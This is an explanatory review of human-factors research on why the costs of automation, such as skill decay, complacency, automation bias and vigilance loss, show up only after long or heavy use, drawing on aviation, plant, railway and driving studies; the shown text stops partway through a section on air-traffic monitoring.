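# Why the cognitive costs of automation can appear only after long or heavy use

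## What it means for an effect of automation to appear late

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do all or part of a task that a person did before or could do. An operator is the person who uses the automation, supervises it or stands ready to replace it, such as a pilot, physician, driver or control-room technician. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have reported that automation changes how operators pay attention and what they can still do by themselves. Some of these changes are harmful and may not appear in a short or easy trial.

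A technician might run a chemical process by hand for years, adjusting valves to hold a temperature near its target, and then spend several more years watching an automatic controller do the adjusting. If the controller fails, the technician has to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on process plants and flight decks, gives reasons to doubt that the technician is as experienced at that point as everyone in the control room assumes.

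### The operator's task after automation

According to Bainbridge, designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove the person from the system. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not automate, which can be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. In a plant, the operator mainly monitors the automatic system and, when it isn't working, steps in or calls someone more experienced. Stepping in takes manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to find the fault and decide how to recover or shut down.

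Manual skill shows in how an operator moves a process from one steady level to another. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators did this smoothly and quickly with a minimum of actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing above and below the target. Much of the difference lies in gain (how far to move the control for a given error) and timing (when to move it). These refinements suffer most when a physical skill goes unused, so after years of supervision a technician may control the plant like a beginner. A practised operator can act on a prediction of how the plant will respond, but one who has lost this skill must make a change, wait for the instruments to react, and correct again. Because industrial processes respond with a delay, a correction that is slightly too large or too late sends the output past the target, and the next correction may send it past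 on the other side.

The swings also make diagnosis harder. When the temperature climbs, the technician cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or they misjudged the last adjustment. Correcting their own errors adds work when they already have too much to do.

An accident on a cruise ship closely resembles this description. Strauch's 2017 review *Ironies of Automation*, which repeats Bainbridge's title, describes how the captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the ship's automatic navigation system. They then raised its steering limit to silence the alarms, handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. When the ship began to turn more and more sharply, the second mate disengaged the system and steered by hand. His corrections set off growing swings that heeled the ship to 24 degrees and injured 298 of the 4,454 people aboard. Strauch, a retired accident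 investigator who had worked on the case, thought it matched Bainbridge's prediction almost exactly. But it supports only part of her argument. The second mate did not know what settings he had inherited, and Strauch offered no evidence that his steering had deteriorated through disuse.

Operators need to know how a process can behave to find faults in it and to work out what to try when it enters an unfamiliar state. Bainbridge argued that supervising an automated process weakens this knowledge because people retrieve efficiently only what they use often. She compared it to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. The knowledge also develops only through use, with feedback on whether an action worked. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute because learners have no framework to make the material meaningful. Bainbridge added that the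 automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later staff would lack.

Besides knowing how the process works in general, the technician needs a picture of what it is doing tonight. This picture, which Bainbridge called working storage, consists less of raw readings than of conclusions drawn from them, such as where the process is heading, what the operator has decided, and what he or she will do next. It takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. When a controller fails without warning, the technician has no such time and must act on minimal information. Even a fully practised operator who had only been watching would face this difficulty, so it can arise without years of disuse.

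Taking over demands more of the operator than normal running does, because something is probably wrong with the process and the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge wrote that the operator should be "more rather than less skilled, and less rather than more loaded" than average, but years of monitoring automation tend to produce the reverse. Calling a supervisor may not help, because the supervisor has had no more practice. In 2010 a petroleum pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and controllers in Edmonton, Canada, mistook the resulting alarms for a harmless break in the flow. According to Strauch, the supervisors they called in accepted the diagnosis. The error lasted more than 17 hours, during which the controllers twice ran the pumps to raise the pressure, which pushed more oil out through the rupture.

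Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to monitor automation. If a computer makes decisions faster than the operator can, and uses more variables, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule it.

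Bainbridge's argument concerns mechanisms and draws on existing studies and reasoning about the operator's task. She ran no experiment of her own and did not estimate how much skill operators lose in a month or a year of supervising automation.

### What "out of the loop" means

Researchers call the technician's predicament the out-of-the-loop problem, meaning the difficulty of taking over a task that one has only been supervising. The "loop" probably comes from control theory, where it refers to the connected parts of a system that sense a state, act on it and sense the result. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, found one of the earliest uses of the phrase in a 1972 American patent for automated aircraft control, which doesn't define it. Some later writers apply it to any driver who no longer physically controls the car, and others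 only to drivers who have also stopped monitoring the road and the system. The project's specialists, from Europe, North America and Japan, also disagreed about what the loop was. They settled on classing drivers as in, on or out of the loop, according to whether they physically control the car and whether they monitor the driving situation.

These losses develop at different speeds. Drivers give up physical control as soon as they switch the automation on, while their awareness of the traffic may fade over minutes and their skill over a much longer period. Some of the losses can therefore appear early. In work from 1979 that both Strauch and Merat and colleagues cite, Wickens and Kessel found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic one.

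The evidence on driving is not settled. Merat and colleagues wrote that there was not yet concrete evidence for the common view that automation makes drivers less involved and therefore less able to intervene. A year earlier, Strauch had cited simulator studies in which drivers of highly automated cars braked considerably later than manual drivers when another vehicle cut in. These delays are evidence that automation slowed drivers' responses in simulators, but they don't establish whether the drivers had stopped looking, were slow to understand what they saw, or needed time to get back to the pedals.

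### Three reasons for lateness

A harmful effect of automation may appear late because it takes time to form, because it has already formed but stays hidden while the automation works, or because it is present from the start but shows only under heavy load. One accident can involve all three. This division organises the sections that follow and is not an established taxonomy.

Skill decay, the loss of an acquired skill through lack of practice, is the clearest example of an effect that needs time. A long leave can cause it as easily as a new machine can. Deskilling refers only to skill that declines because automation has taken over the work that sustained it, but the term applies to workforces as well as individuals. A workforce can lose skill without any individual forgetting anything, when experienced staff retire and their successors never do the manual work. Checking may also change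 gradually. Bainbridge expected operators to monitor an automatic system less effectively after it had run acceptably for a long time. If researchers test a new controller for a day and find no loss of skill, their finding may be correct for that day but is weak evidence about the third year of use.

Masking occurs when good performance with an aid hides a decline in what the operator can do without it. If a controller holds a plant's temperature on target, the production records look equally good whether or not the technician could still do the same manually. Detecting the decline requires a withdrawal test, which measures the operator's performance after the aid is removed. A breakdown tests the operator in much the same way, but without preparation.

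Strauch described a fatal 1994 crash near Columbus, Ohio, that shows how a pilot's serious weakness can go unnoticed flight after flight. The captain of a Jetstream 41, a turboprop airliner, had twice failed a qualifying flight examination before passing on the second attempt, and had trouble with instrument approaches both times. A colleague told investigators that he usually let the autopilot fly those approaches. The autopilot controlled the flight path, but the captain had to manage the airspeed himself. For at least the 90 days before the accident, he had flown in visual conditions, where the view outside helps a pilot judge speed. On the last flight, in freezing weather with light snow, he had only his instruments. The autopilot held the path accurately while he let the speed fall below what the aircraft needed to stay in the air. His weakness predated the automation, so the case is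 not evidence that automation erodes skill.

Automation can also conceal the state of the equipment. An automatic controller may counteract the effects of a developing fault so well that no trend is visible until the process is beyond control, which Bainbridge called "camouflage". On a Boeing 747SP bound for San Francisco, one of the four engines lost power at 41,000 feet. The autopilot kept the aircraft on course with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. According to Strauch, the pilots recovered control only seconds before it would have hit the ocean. Their difficulty need not reflect any decline in flying skill, because they had to take over late, when the problem was already at its worst.

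Other effects may require only competition for the operator's attention, not months of use. Complacency means checking automation less than a stated standard requires, so that its failures go unnoticed or are noticed late. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. An operator may therefore check an aid adequately on a quiet afternoon but miss its failures on a busy one. A related tendency, automation bias, is relying on an aid's advice, or on its silence, instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Acting on an aid's wrong recommendation is called a commission error, as when a physician prescribes a drug because the software wrongly recommends it.

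Workload can also determine whether automation helps, since clumsy automation saves effort when work is light but adds effort when work is heavy. An example would be a navigation computer that needs reprogramming during a difficult approach. A trial on an easy route would show the saving but not the added work.

A longer trial therefore solves only part of the problem. Suppose a hospital or plant runs a two-year trial with the aid always on and the work always light. Skills would have time to decay, but the evaluators could miss it because nobody works without the aid. They could also miss complacency because nothing competes for attention. A single demanding hour might reveal the complacency, but it could not show how two years without practice affect a skill.

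### Prolonged and intense use

Researchers use "prolonged" for very different lengths of time. It can mean minutes on watch, as in Bainbridge's remark that people cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. It can also mean months or years of use, during which an operator stops practising, or a generation of staff, as people who learned the work by hand retire. Findings from one timescale do not readily transfer to another. An experimenter can study half an hour of monitoring in an afternoon, but would need decades of records to study staff turnover.

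Hours of use are also a poor measure of exposure for studying skill loss. On Bainbridge's account, skill loss depends on how much practice the operator misses. If two pilots log the same time on autopilot, the one who regularly flies by hand should keep more manual skill.

"Intense" here means many demands at once, rather than frequent use or long hours. A physician who consults an aid for five minutes while several patients need decisions is using it intensely. A technician who watches a stable plant all night is not, despite the long hours. A failure can make this kind of quiet monitoring intense within seconds. In 2009 the pilots of an Airbus A330 were cruising over the Atlantic at night when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Several speed and stall alarms sounded together and, according to Strauch, interfered with the pilots' attempt to find the cause. The aircraft crashed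 into the ocean, killing everyone on board.

### What Strauch found still unresolved

More than three decades after Bainbridge's paper, Strauch judged that the difficulties she described remained. He doubted that they would go away as long as designers cannot rule out unforeseen faults, because someone must stay available to deal with them. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) had similarly judged, in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

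According to Strauch, researchers had not yet identified procedures that let operators use automation fully while keeping their vigilance and their manual and cognitive skills, or learned how best to display information so that an operator can find the common cause of several alarms. Strauch also says that designers kept adding functions faster than companies could train people to use them, and that regulators tended to learn of new technology too late to write rules for it.

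Even a familiar error recurred despite experience. In three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, pilots failed to monitor their airspeed, which they believed the autothrottle (the automatic speed control) was managing. The airline in the 2013 accident, at San Francisco, required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

Strauch notes that two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States in 1983, but the latest fatal airline accidents he could cite there were in 2009 and 2013. He thought the improvement was probably real and credited it partly to more reliable hardware and software. Automation may therefore weaken operators in some respects while the total number of accidents falls. His cases do not show how often operators fail when they take over from automation, because in nearly all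 of them something went badly wrong, and he had no count of successful takeovers.

The people in these accidents were also trained professionals working within one complex system, and Strauch warned that many assumptions about operators are based on such people. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, raised the same concern about generative AI, programs that produce text and other finished work on request. Researchers established the classical effects of automation only in trained operators with bounded tasks. Pak and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether those effects persist, grow stronger or change among nearly a billion users, most of whom lack comparable training and can ask about anything.

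## How trust and checking change with experience

People who start using an automatic aid, even with training, have little evidence about how often it will be right. Experience supplies that evidence, which can change their trust (the expectation that the aid will do its job) and their checking (the effort they spend comparing its output with other information). Researchers usually measure trust by asking people for ratings and measure checking by recording what they look at, and the ratings sometimes don't match the behaviour.

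*The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) describes early trust in a new technology as vague and unstable, settling as people learn about the system. A short trial may therefore end before users' trust has settled.

### Two feedback loops

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, described the process as two feedback loops. In the first, correct advice leads the operator to trust the aid more and put less effort into checking it. As long as the aid is right, checking less saves work and does no harm, which encourages the operator to check even less the next time. Manzey and colleagues compared this to "learned carelessness", an idea they took from Luedtke and Moebus (2005). In the second loop, a failure lowers trust and makes the operator check again. They expected a single failure to have a much larger effect than a single success.

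Checking less can also hide the errors that would show a person the need to check more. Suppose a hospital aid gives wrong advice once in 100 cases, and its errors go unnoticed unless someone checks. A physician who handles 20 cases a day and checks every recommendation will find an error about once a week. A colleague who checks one recommendation in ten will find one about every ten weeks. The colleague sees fewer errors from the same aid and may reasonably conclude that it needs even less checking.

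Distrust can reinforce itself in a similar way. An operator who switches off an automatic controller cannot watch it work, and so may never learn that it has improved. Two people who start with slightly different levels of trust may end up with very different levels, because one keeps using the controller and sees it work well while the other works manually.

Lee and Moray (1992) measured how trust changed from trial to trial as participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could set each of the plant's two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust after each. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust had risen mildly while the pump was reliable, and it dropped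 sharply after each fault.

Lee and Moray modelled trust on a given trial as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. Because the model includes earlier trust, a fault continues to affect trust after it has ended. Lee's thesis at the University of Illinois, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, likewise reported that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

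People tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and to take over when they trusted it less. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in their use of automatic control. Long use could therefore increase reliance even if trust in the automation stays the same, because operators may lose confidence in their manual skill after months without practice, a possibility that an experiment lasting a few days cannot test.

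### A worked illustration

A simple rule with invented numbers illustrates how unequal gains and losses add up. In it, T stands for trust, on a scale from 0 to 1.

After a correct result: new T = T + 0.0324 × (1 − T)

After a failure: new T = 0.6 × T

Each success closes about 3.2% of the remaining gap between current trust and complete trust, while each failure removes 40% of current trust. If an operator's trust starts at 0.70, one failure lowers it to 0.42, and the next success adds 0.019. Trust is 0.51 after five successes, 0.58 after ten, and back at 0.70 after 20.

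The rule also shows how operators can react strongly to failures and still have very high trust in everyday use. If failures occur at random and the operator notices all of them, trust settles around a level where the average gain balances the average loss. That level is 0.42 with one failure in ten uses, 0.89 with one in 100, and 0.99 with one in 1,000. Higher trust in a more reliable aid is appropriate, but if checking falls as trust rises, operators of the most reliable aids will be the least likely to be checking when a failure occurs.

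Yang and colleagues measured the actual size of such steps in a much easier task. They showed 75 adults a series of pictures, then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, a participant chose which of two pictures had appeared before, received a recommendation from an aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. The aid was correct in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. On a scale from 0 to 100, wrong advice lowered trust by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points, and correct advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. A failure therefore lowered trust roughly three times as much as a success raised it. In the invented rule, the fall from 0.70 is about 15 times the first gain after it.

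Two of these results bear on learned carelessness. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when participants followed it and ended up with the wrong answer, but by 3.7 when they kept to a correct first choice, so an error that does no harm is a weaker warning. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it led participants to change a wrong first choice, and by 1.2 when it confirmed a right one. If this holds elsewhere, trust in a good aid would grow fastest among the people least able to judge it.

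The experiment is a limited model of work. Participants could check the aid only against their own memory, and they received feedback after every trial, which few workplaces provide. For those tested in person, the 40 trials took about nine minutes. The experiment therefore measured what people said about their trust, but not whether they would have checked the aid less.

### What people stop checking

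Manzey and colleagues recorded checking directly. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised AutoCAMS 2.0, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system ran itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An alarm then came on, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an aid that named the fault. One version did only that, a second also recommended what to do, and a third carried out its plan once the student confirmed it. The fourth group had no aid.

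Before the experiment, the researchers worked out which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis. This gave them a standard for judging the students' checking, which the definition of complacency requires. Students could click to open the readings for ten seconds at a time, and the computer logged each click. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect and warned them to check it.

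The aided groups used the aid for three 40-minute blocks, and it correctly diagnosed six faults in each. As the blocks went on, the students opened fewer of the readings that were useful for checking a diagnosis. But they still opened an average of 93.5% of the strictly necessary ones, with no significant decline. Manzey and colleagues thought this could count as an improvement, since the students had learned to skip information they didn't need. If the study had only counted clicks, the same behaviour would have looked like growing complacency.

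Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which they could confirm only by intervening in the system and watching what happened. On the most complex faults, the group with the most automated aid completed significantly fewer steps than the other two groups, mostly because they skipped the interventions.

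At the end of the third aided block, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Eighteen of the 42 aided students accepted it, a commission error, while only one of the 14 students without an aid failed to identify the same fault. The type of aid made no significant difference. Eleven of the 18 accepted the diagnosis even though they had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. They and the others who accepted it spent about as long on each reading as usual, whereas students who caught the error spent longer than in earlier blocks, apparently because they noticed that something did not fit.

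The click log therefore showed only part of the problem. People may continue a checking routine while paying little attention to what it shows, as a driver may glance in the mirror and not register the car behind. An employer who audits whether staff open the right screens would find nothing wrong.

Manzey and his colleagues had already used this kind of task in two 2008 studies with Bahner as first author. According to their later summary, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one study and 75% in the other. Most of these participants had tended not to verify the aid's diagnoses properly. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for instance in training, were more inclined to skip verification. In the study by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, participants also checked less over time. The gap between 21% and 75% is a reason not to treat any one laboratory figure as the likely error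 rate at work.

### Five correct diagnoses or twenty

If correct advice gradually makes people careless, they should miss more failures after a long run of it than after a short one. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested this with 88 other engineering students, all using the most automated aid. Each student attended two practice sessions and then an experimental session on a third day.

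The researchers divided the students into four groups of 22. Two groups worked for 30 minutes and received five correct diagnoses before the aid gave a wrong one. The other two worked for two hours and received 20 correct diagnoses first. In each pair, one group also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, so the final wrong diagnosis was its second. The researchers told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks, so nobody could guess when the session would end. The number of students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis was as follows.

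| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| Both lengths together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

An earlier failure by the aid made a significant difference, but the length of the run of correct diagnoses did not. Six of the 44 students who had a run of five made the error, as did five of the 44 who had a run of 20. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, those with the shorter run made twice as many errors, but the numbers are so small that this could easily be chance.

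Trust changed as expected. In the two-hour group without an early failure, trust ratings rose over the first three blocks, then fell at the end to slightly below their starting level. In the group with an early failure, trust dropped immediately and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. A second failure lowered it again, but by less.

Although trust rose, checking did not change significantly from block to block in either group. The two-hour group without an early failure opened 92.0% of the necessary readings, and the group with one opened 97.4%. The students who had seen a failure kept checking at a high rate even as their trust returned.

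The researchers also stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided whether to accept the final diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Six of the 11 who accepted it had skipped necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not report them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

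These results do not fit well with the claim that longer use breeds more complacency. Success raised trust, as the first part of the loop predicts, but over two hours people did not check less as their trust rose, and missed failures did not increase. Either the link from trust to less checking is weak, or it takes longer to form.

Manzey and colleagues named short duration as a general limitation of laboratory experiments, though they did not use it to explain why they found no effect of run length. They wrote that the kind of effects they studied usually develop over "months and years" in real work, while a laboratory has to imitate the process in a couple of hours, and that it was hard to assess how this had affected the strength of their findings. Slow development could explain why errors did not increase with longer runs, but the experiment did not test this. If no experiment of practical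 length can show the effect, evidence for it has to come from the workplace.

The experiment was also a weaker test than the contrast between 5 and 20 suggests. All the students had already practised with an aid that made no mistakes, so even those given the short run had some favourable experience before it. They were fresh from training and knew they were taking part in a study. Because the counts are small, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 16 percentage points fewer errors after the longer run to about 12 points more, so the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in complacency.

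### Whether the first failure is special

Some researchers describe a first-failure effect, in which people handle the first failure of an aid worse than later ones. One experiment supports this idea, with error rates of 20.4% at the first failure and 4.5% at the second. The earlier Bahner studies also support it. Several researchers therefore propose exposing operators to failures during training.

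The size of the effect is much less certain. In the first experiment, 18 of 42 students missed the first failure they met, but in the second 9 of 44 did, although both used the same simulation and similar students. Among students who had met an early failure, two still accepted the final diagnosis after 20 correct ones, and none did after five. This might mean that the effect of an early failure fades, but with only two students, the difference could be due to chance.

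The cause is also unclear. A person who has met one wrong diagnosis expects less of the aid but has also had a chance to learn what a wrong diagnosis looks like, and the design cannot separate these two explanations. The larger effect of failures on trust does not depend on surprise at a first failure. Yang and colleagues still found it when the aid was wrong in 12 of 40 trials.

If first failures are the dangerous ones, the reliability of an aid affects when the danger appears. A trial that covers 200 uses of an aid that fails once in 1,000 has about an 82% chance of including no failures. In that case, the evaluators would see satisfied users and good results, and the users would meet their first failure later, in ordinary service, possibly after months of checks that had found nothing. On this account, the harm appears late because the first failure happens late, even if the users were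 no more careful in the first week.

### Drivers

Partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, seems well suited to studying slower changes, because people use the same system on the same roads for months and cameras can record where they look. But Mbelekani and Bengler argue in *Systemizing Long-Term Research* that researchers have neglected the long-term effects of automation on behaviour. Long-term studies are expensive, and researchers struggle to define how long is long enough for behaviour to change.

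Mbelekani and Bengler also distinguish long-term effects from learning effects, which makes any field trial harder to interpret. A driver who looks at the road less in the second month may have become careless, or may have learned that the system copes well on a particular motorway and may still watch closely at the junctions where it does not. Attention averaged over all roads would not distinguish these two cases. The same difficulty arose when the AutoCAMS students stopped opening readings they did not need.

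Short simulator studies show that some of the cost appears without long use. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes an experiment at Macquarie University by George Nasser, Ben Morrison and colleagues. Participants covered about six kilometres in a simulator, with and without automation. With automation, they rated their awareness of the situation higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards, both those they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

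Nasser explained that drivers pay less attention to what the automation is doing as they come to trust the vehicle more. That may be right, but a six-kilometre drive is too short to show trust building up over weeks. The slower reactions are better evidence of an immediate effect, which months of use might or might not increase. The ratings also suggest that drivers judge their own attention poorly, so a long-term study that relied on questionnaires could miss a decline.

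Downes also reports Nasser's example of a fatal Tesla crash in the United States in 2016. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes, and the driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The system did not respond to a truck crossing the road, and the driver did not intervene. His behaviour fits learned carelessness, but the account does not show how he drove when the car was new.

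### Railway signallers after years of use

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed people with far longer experience, British railway signallers who worked with Automatic Route Setting. This system uses the timetable to set train routes and decides which train goes first when some are late. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to anticipate its choices. They can block it from setting routes on a section of track or set a route themselves before it does.

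All 21 signallers had worked with the system for at least five years. A researcher made 24 observations of 90 minutes each, at eight workstations in four signalling centres, and noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. The signallers also rated their agreement with 19 statements about things such as the system's reliability, its competence and how well they understood it.

On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time purely monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. Individual signallers spent from 16% to 73% of the time monitoring and from 4% to 66% on unrelated activity, although those at the same workstation faced nearly the same traffic. The longest anyone left a workstation was just under three minutes. After five or more years with the system, all of them still monitored it.

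This is some evidence against a loop that continues until people stop checking. But the signallers had reasons to keep watching. They agreed that the system performed well in normal running but rated its performance during disruptions as poor, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Periodic disruptions may have limited their trust by exposing them to failures, which they would rarely see with an aid that almost never fails.

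Balfe and colleagues then compared signallers who intervened less than others at the same workstation with those who intervened more. Those who intervened less expressed more overall trust and agreed more strongly that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. The groups differed on two of the three statements about understanding, but on only one of the six about reliability and competence. Earlier laboratory studies had generally found that reliability and competence mattered most. The difference may arise partly because a railway will not keep a signalling system that often breaks down. If everyone regards the equipment as dependable, its dependability can hardly explain why some people intervene more than others.

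A signaller who rarely intervenes could understand the system well enough to know when it will choose well and concentrate on the rest, or could have stopped caring what it does. Signallers who spent more time on unrelated activities found it easier to understand what the system did, but were also more confident that it was right when they themselves were unsure, which Balfe and colleagues saw as possibly linked to complacency. Time spent monitoring, the measure closest to checking, showed no relation to any of the trust statements.

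The comparisons rest on only eight signallers in the low-intervention group and five in the high-intervention group. Nineteen statements and three kinds of behaviour give 57 possible comparisons. Nine passed the usual 5% threshold, and about three would be expected to pass by chance. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days when traffic reportedly ran smoothly, intervened far more on one day than on the other, so a single session may not represent a person's habits.

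Balfe and colleagues observed the signallers only after years of use and had no record of how they had worked in their first months. Someone who monitored for 16% of a shift may always have worked that way or may have changed gradually. The researchers also did not test whether the signallers who monitored least would miss more of the system's bad decisions.

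## Why failures of monitoring show under heavy workload

An operator may miss an automation failure because their attention has weakened during a long watch or shifted to another task. Evaluators need to test operators on long watches to find the first problem and with competing tasks to find the second.

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 in clear weather. The crew were concentrating on a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. They were busy with another task, and nothing in the account suggests that a long watch had worn them out.

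### Attention during a long watch

Researchers call the decline in detection over a period of monitoring the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied it in the 1940s because wartime radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. They had no other task and no automation to rely on, so neither competition from other tasks nor complacency can explain the decline.

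Most of the loss came early, and a later analysis of 37 studies with simple signals supports this pattern. The loss was small for signals that people could see without moving their eyes, and it was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It also occurs within a single watch. If rest restores attention, a year-long trial made up of 20-minute sessions could miss most of the loss that a single two-hour session would show.

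Gouraud and colleagues cite later work by Joel Warm, an American psychologist, and others, who found that monitoring is stressful and takes considerable mental effort, rather than being restful as previously thought. In a simulated 40-minute drive in a partially automated car, people who watched for hazards reported high workload and stress. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and fewer when the monitoring was more demanding. One possible explanation is that sustained monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention.

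Warm also argued that automation makes the decrement more likely, however good the display is, because it turns people who control a system into supervisors. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrasts this view with research on better displays and cites a simulation of unmanned aircraft in which operators got worse at detecting threat warnings within about 32 minutes. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, likewise treats supervising automatic systems as a continuation of the surveillance problems of the Second World War.

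Attention can also drift to thoughts unrelated to the work. In the studies that Gouraud and colleagues reviewed, estimates of how much time people spend this way range from 24% to 60%. In one of these studies, Casner and Schooler had pilots fly the approach to an airport in a simulator. When there was more automation and the system needed no input from them, the pilots thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may free attention to wander, but they allow that the wandering may come first.

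### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on how people monitor automation when they have other tasks to attend to. The experiments involved 40 people in all and used a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults.

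Each participant used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window and worked pumps to hold the fuel in two tanks at a set level. A computer handled a third task, monitoring four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a malfunction shifted a gauge's pointer from its normal position. When the computer detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

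For some participants, the computer caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Participants whose automation varied in reliability detected 82% of the malfunctions that it missed, compared with 33% for those whose automation was constant.

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in the first ten-minute block, but it was in each of the 11 blocks that followed. According to the 1993 paper, the groups diverged at about 20 minutes. After the fourth block, the variable group detected more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. In the last two blocks, the researchers switched the automation off, so participants had to find every malfunction themselves. The constant group improved but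 still did not reach the variable group's level.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the idea that people who encounter something unchanging form a fixed view of it early and stop questioning it. Monitoring depended on whether the automation's reliability varied, not on how high it was. They found no significant difference between people whose automation missed 2 of 16 malfunctions and people whose automation missed 7.

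Automation of constant reliability may still have improved the overall result. The computer caught about 72% of malfunctions on average in both conditions. With the ones that people caught, the total was roughly 81% with constant reliability and 95% with variable reliability. According to Gouraud and colleagues, participants who watched the gauges without automation detected over 70%. For the less reliable of the constant-reliability systems, the combined total was about 71%, which is hardly better than manual work. Evaluators who counted only the malfunctions that nobody caught might correctly conclude that constant-reliability automation was helping overall, but they would not see that people were missing two out of three of its failures.

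In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected nearly all the failures, regardless of whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. People who also had two other tasks severely neglected the same gauges under the same automation.

This is good evidence that competition matters, but leaves some doubt about how. If participants in the constant group had moved attention from the gauges to their manual tasks, they might have tracked the target or managed the fuel better than the variable group, but they did neither. The extra attention may have brought no measurable gain, or the variable group may have divided its time more efficiently. A companion experiment in the 1992 report gives the competition account some support. When the computer took over tracking or fuel management for ten minutes, participants responded faster to the gauges, which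 they were monitoring manually. However, the benefit faded with practice, and each group had only six people.

Some of the neglect may reflect participants following instructions. The researchers told them to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, but also that the computer was not completely reliable and that they must catch what it missed. The instructions cannot explain the difference between the groups, since everyone received the same ones.

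### Two hours with one task

A few years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), two researchers at the Federal Aviation Administration, had looked for complacency and found little. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, they asked 40 students to watch a simulated radar display for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to find conflicts, meaning two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had an aid that alerted them to conflicts, but it missed one about midway through the first half-hour and another in the last 10 to 15 minutes.

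Thackray and Touchstone expected students with the aid to search less and less, and so take longer than unaided students to find conflicts it missed, especially near the end. The average detection times for the two conflicts showed the opposite pattern.

| | Early conflict | Late conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| Students without it | 14.1 | 23.9 |

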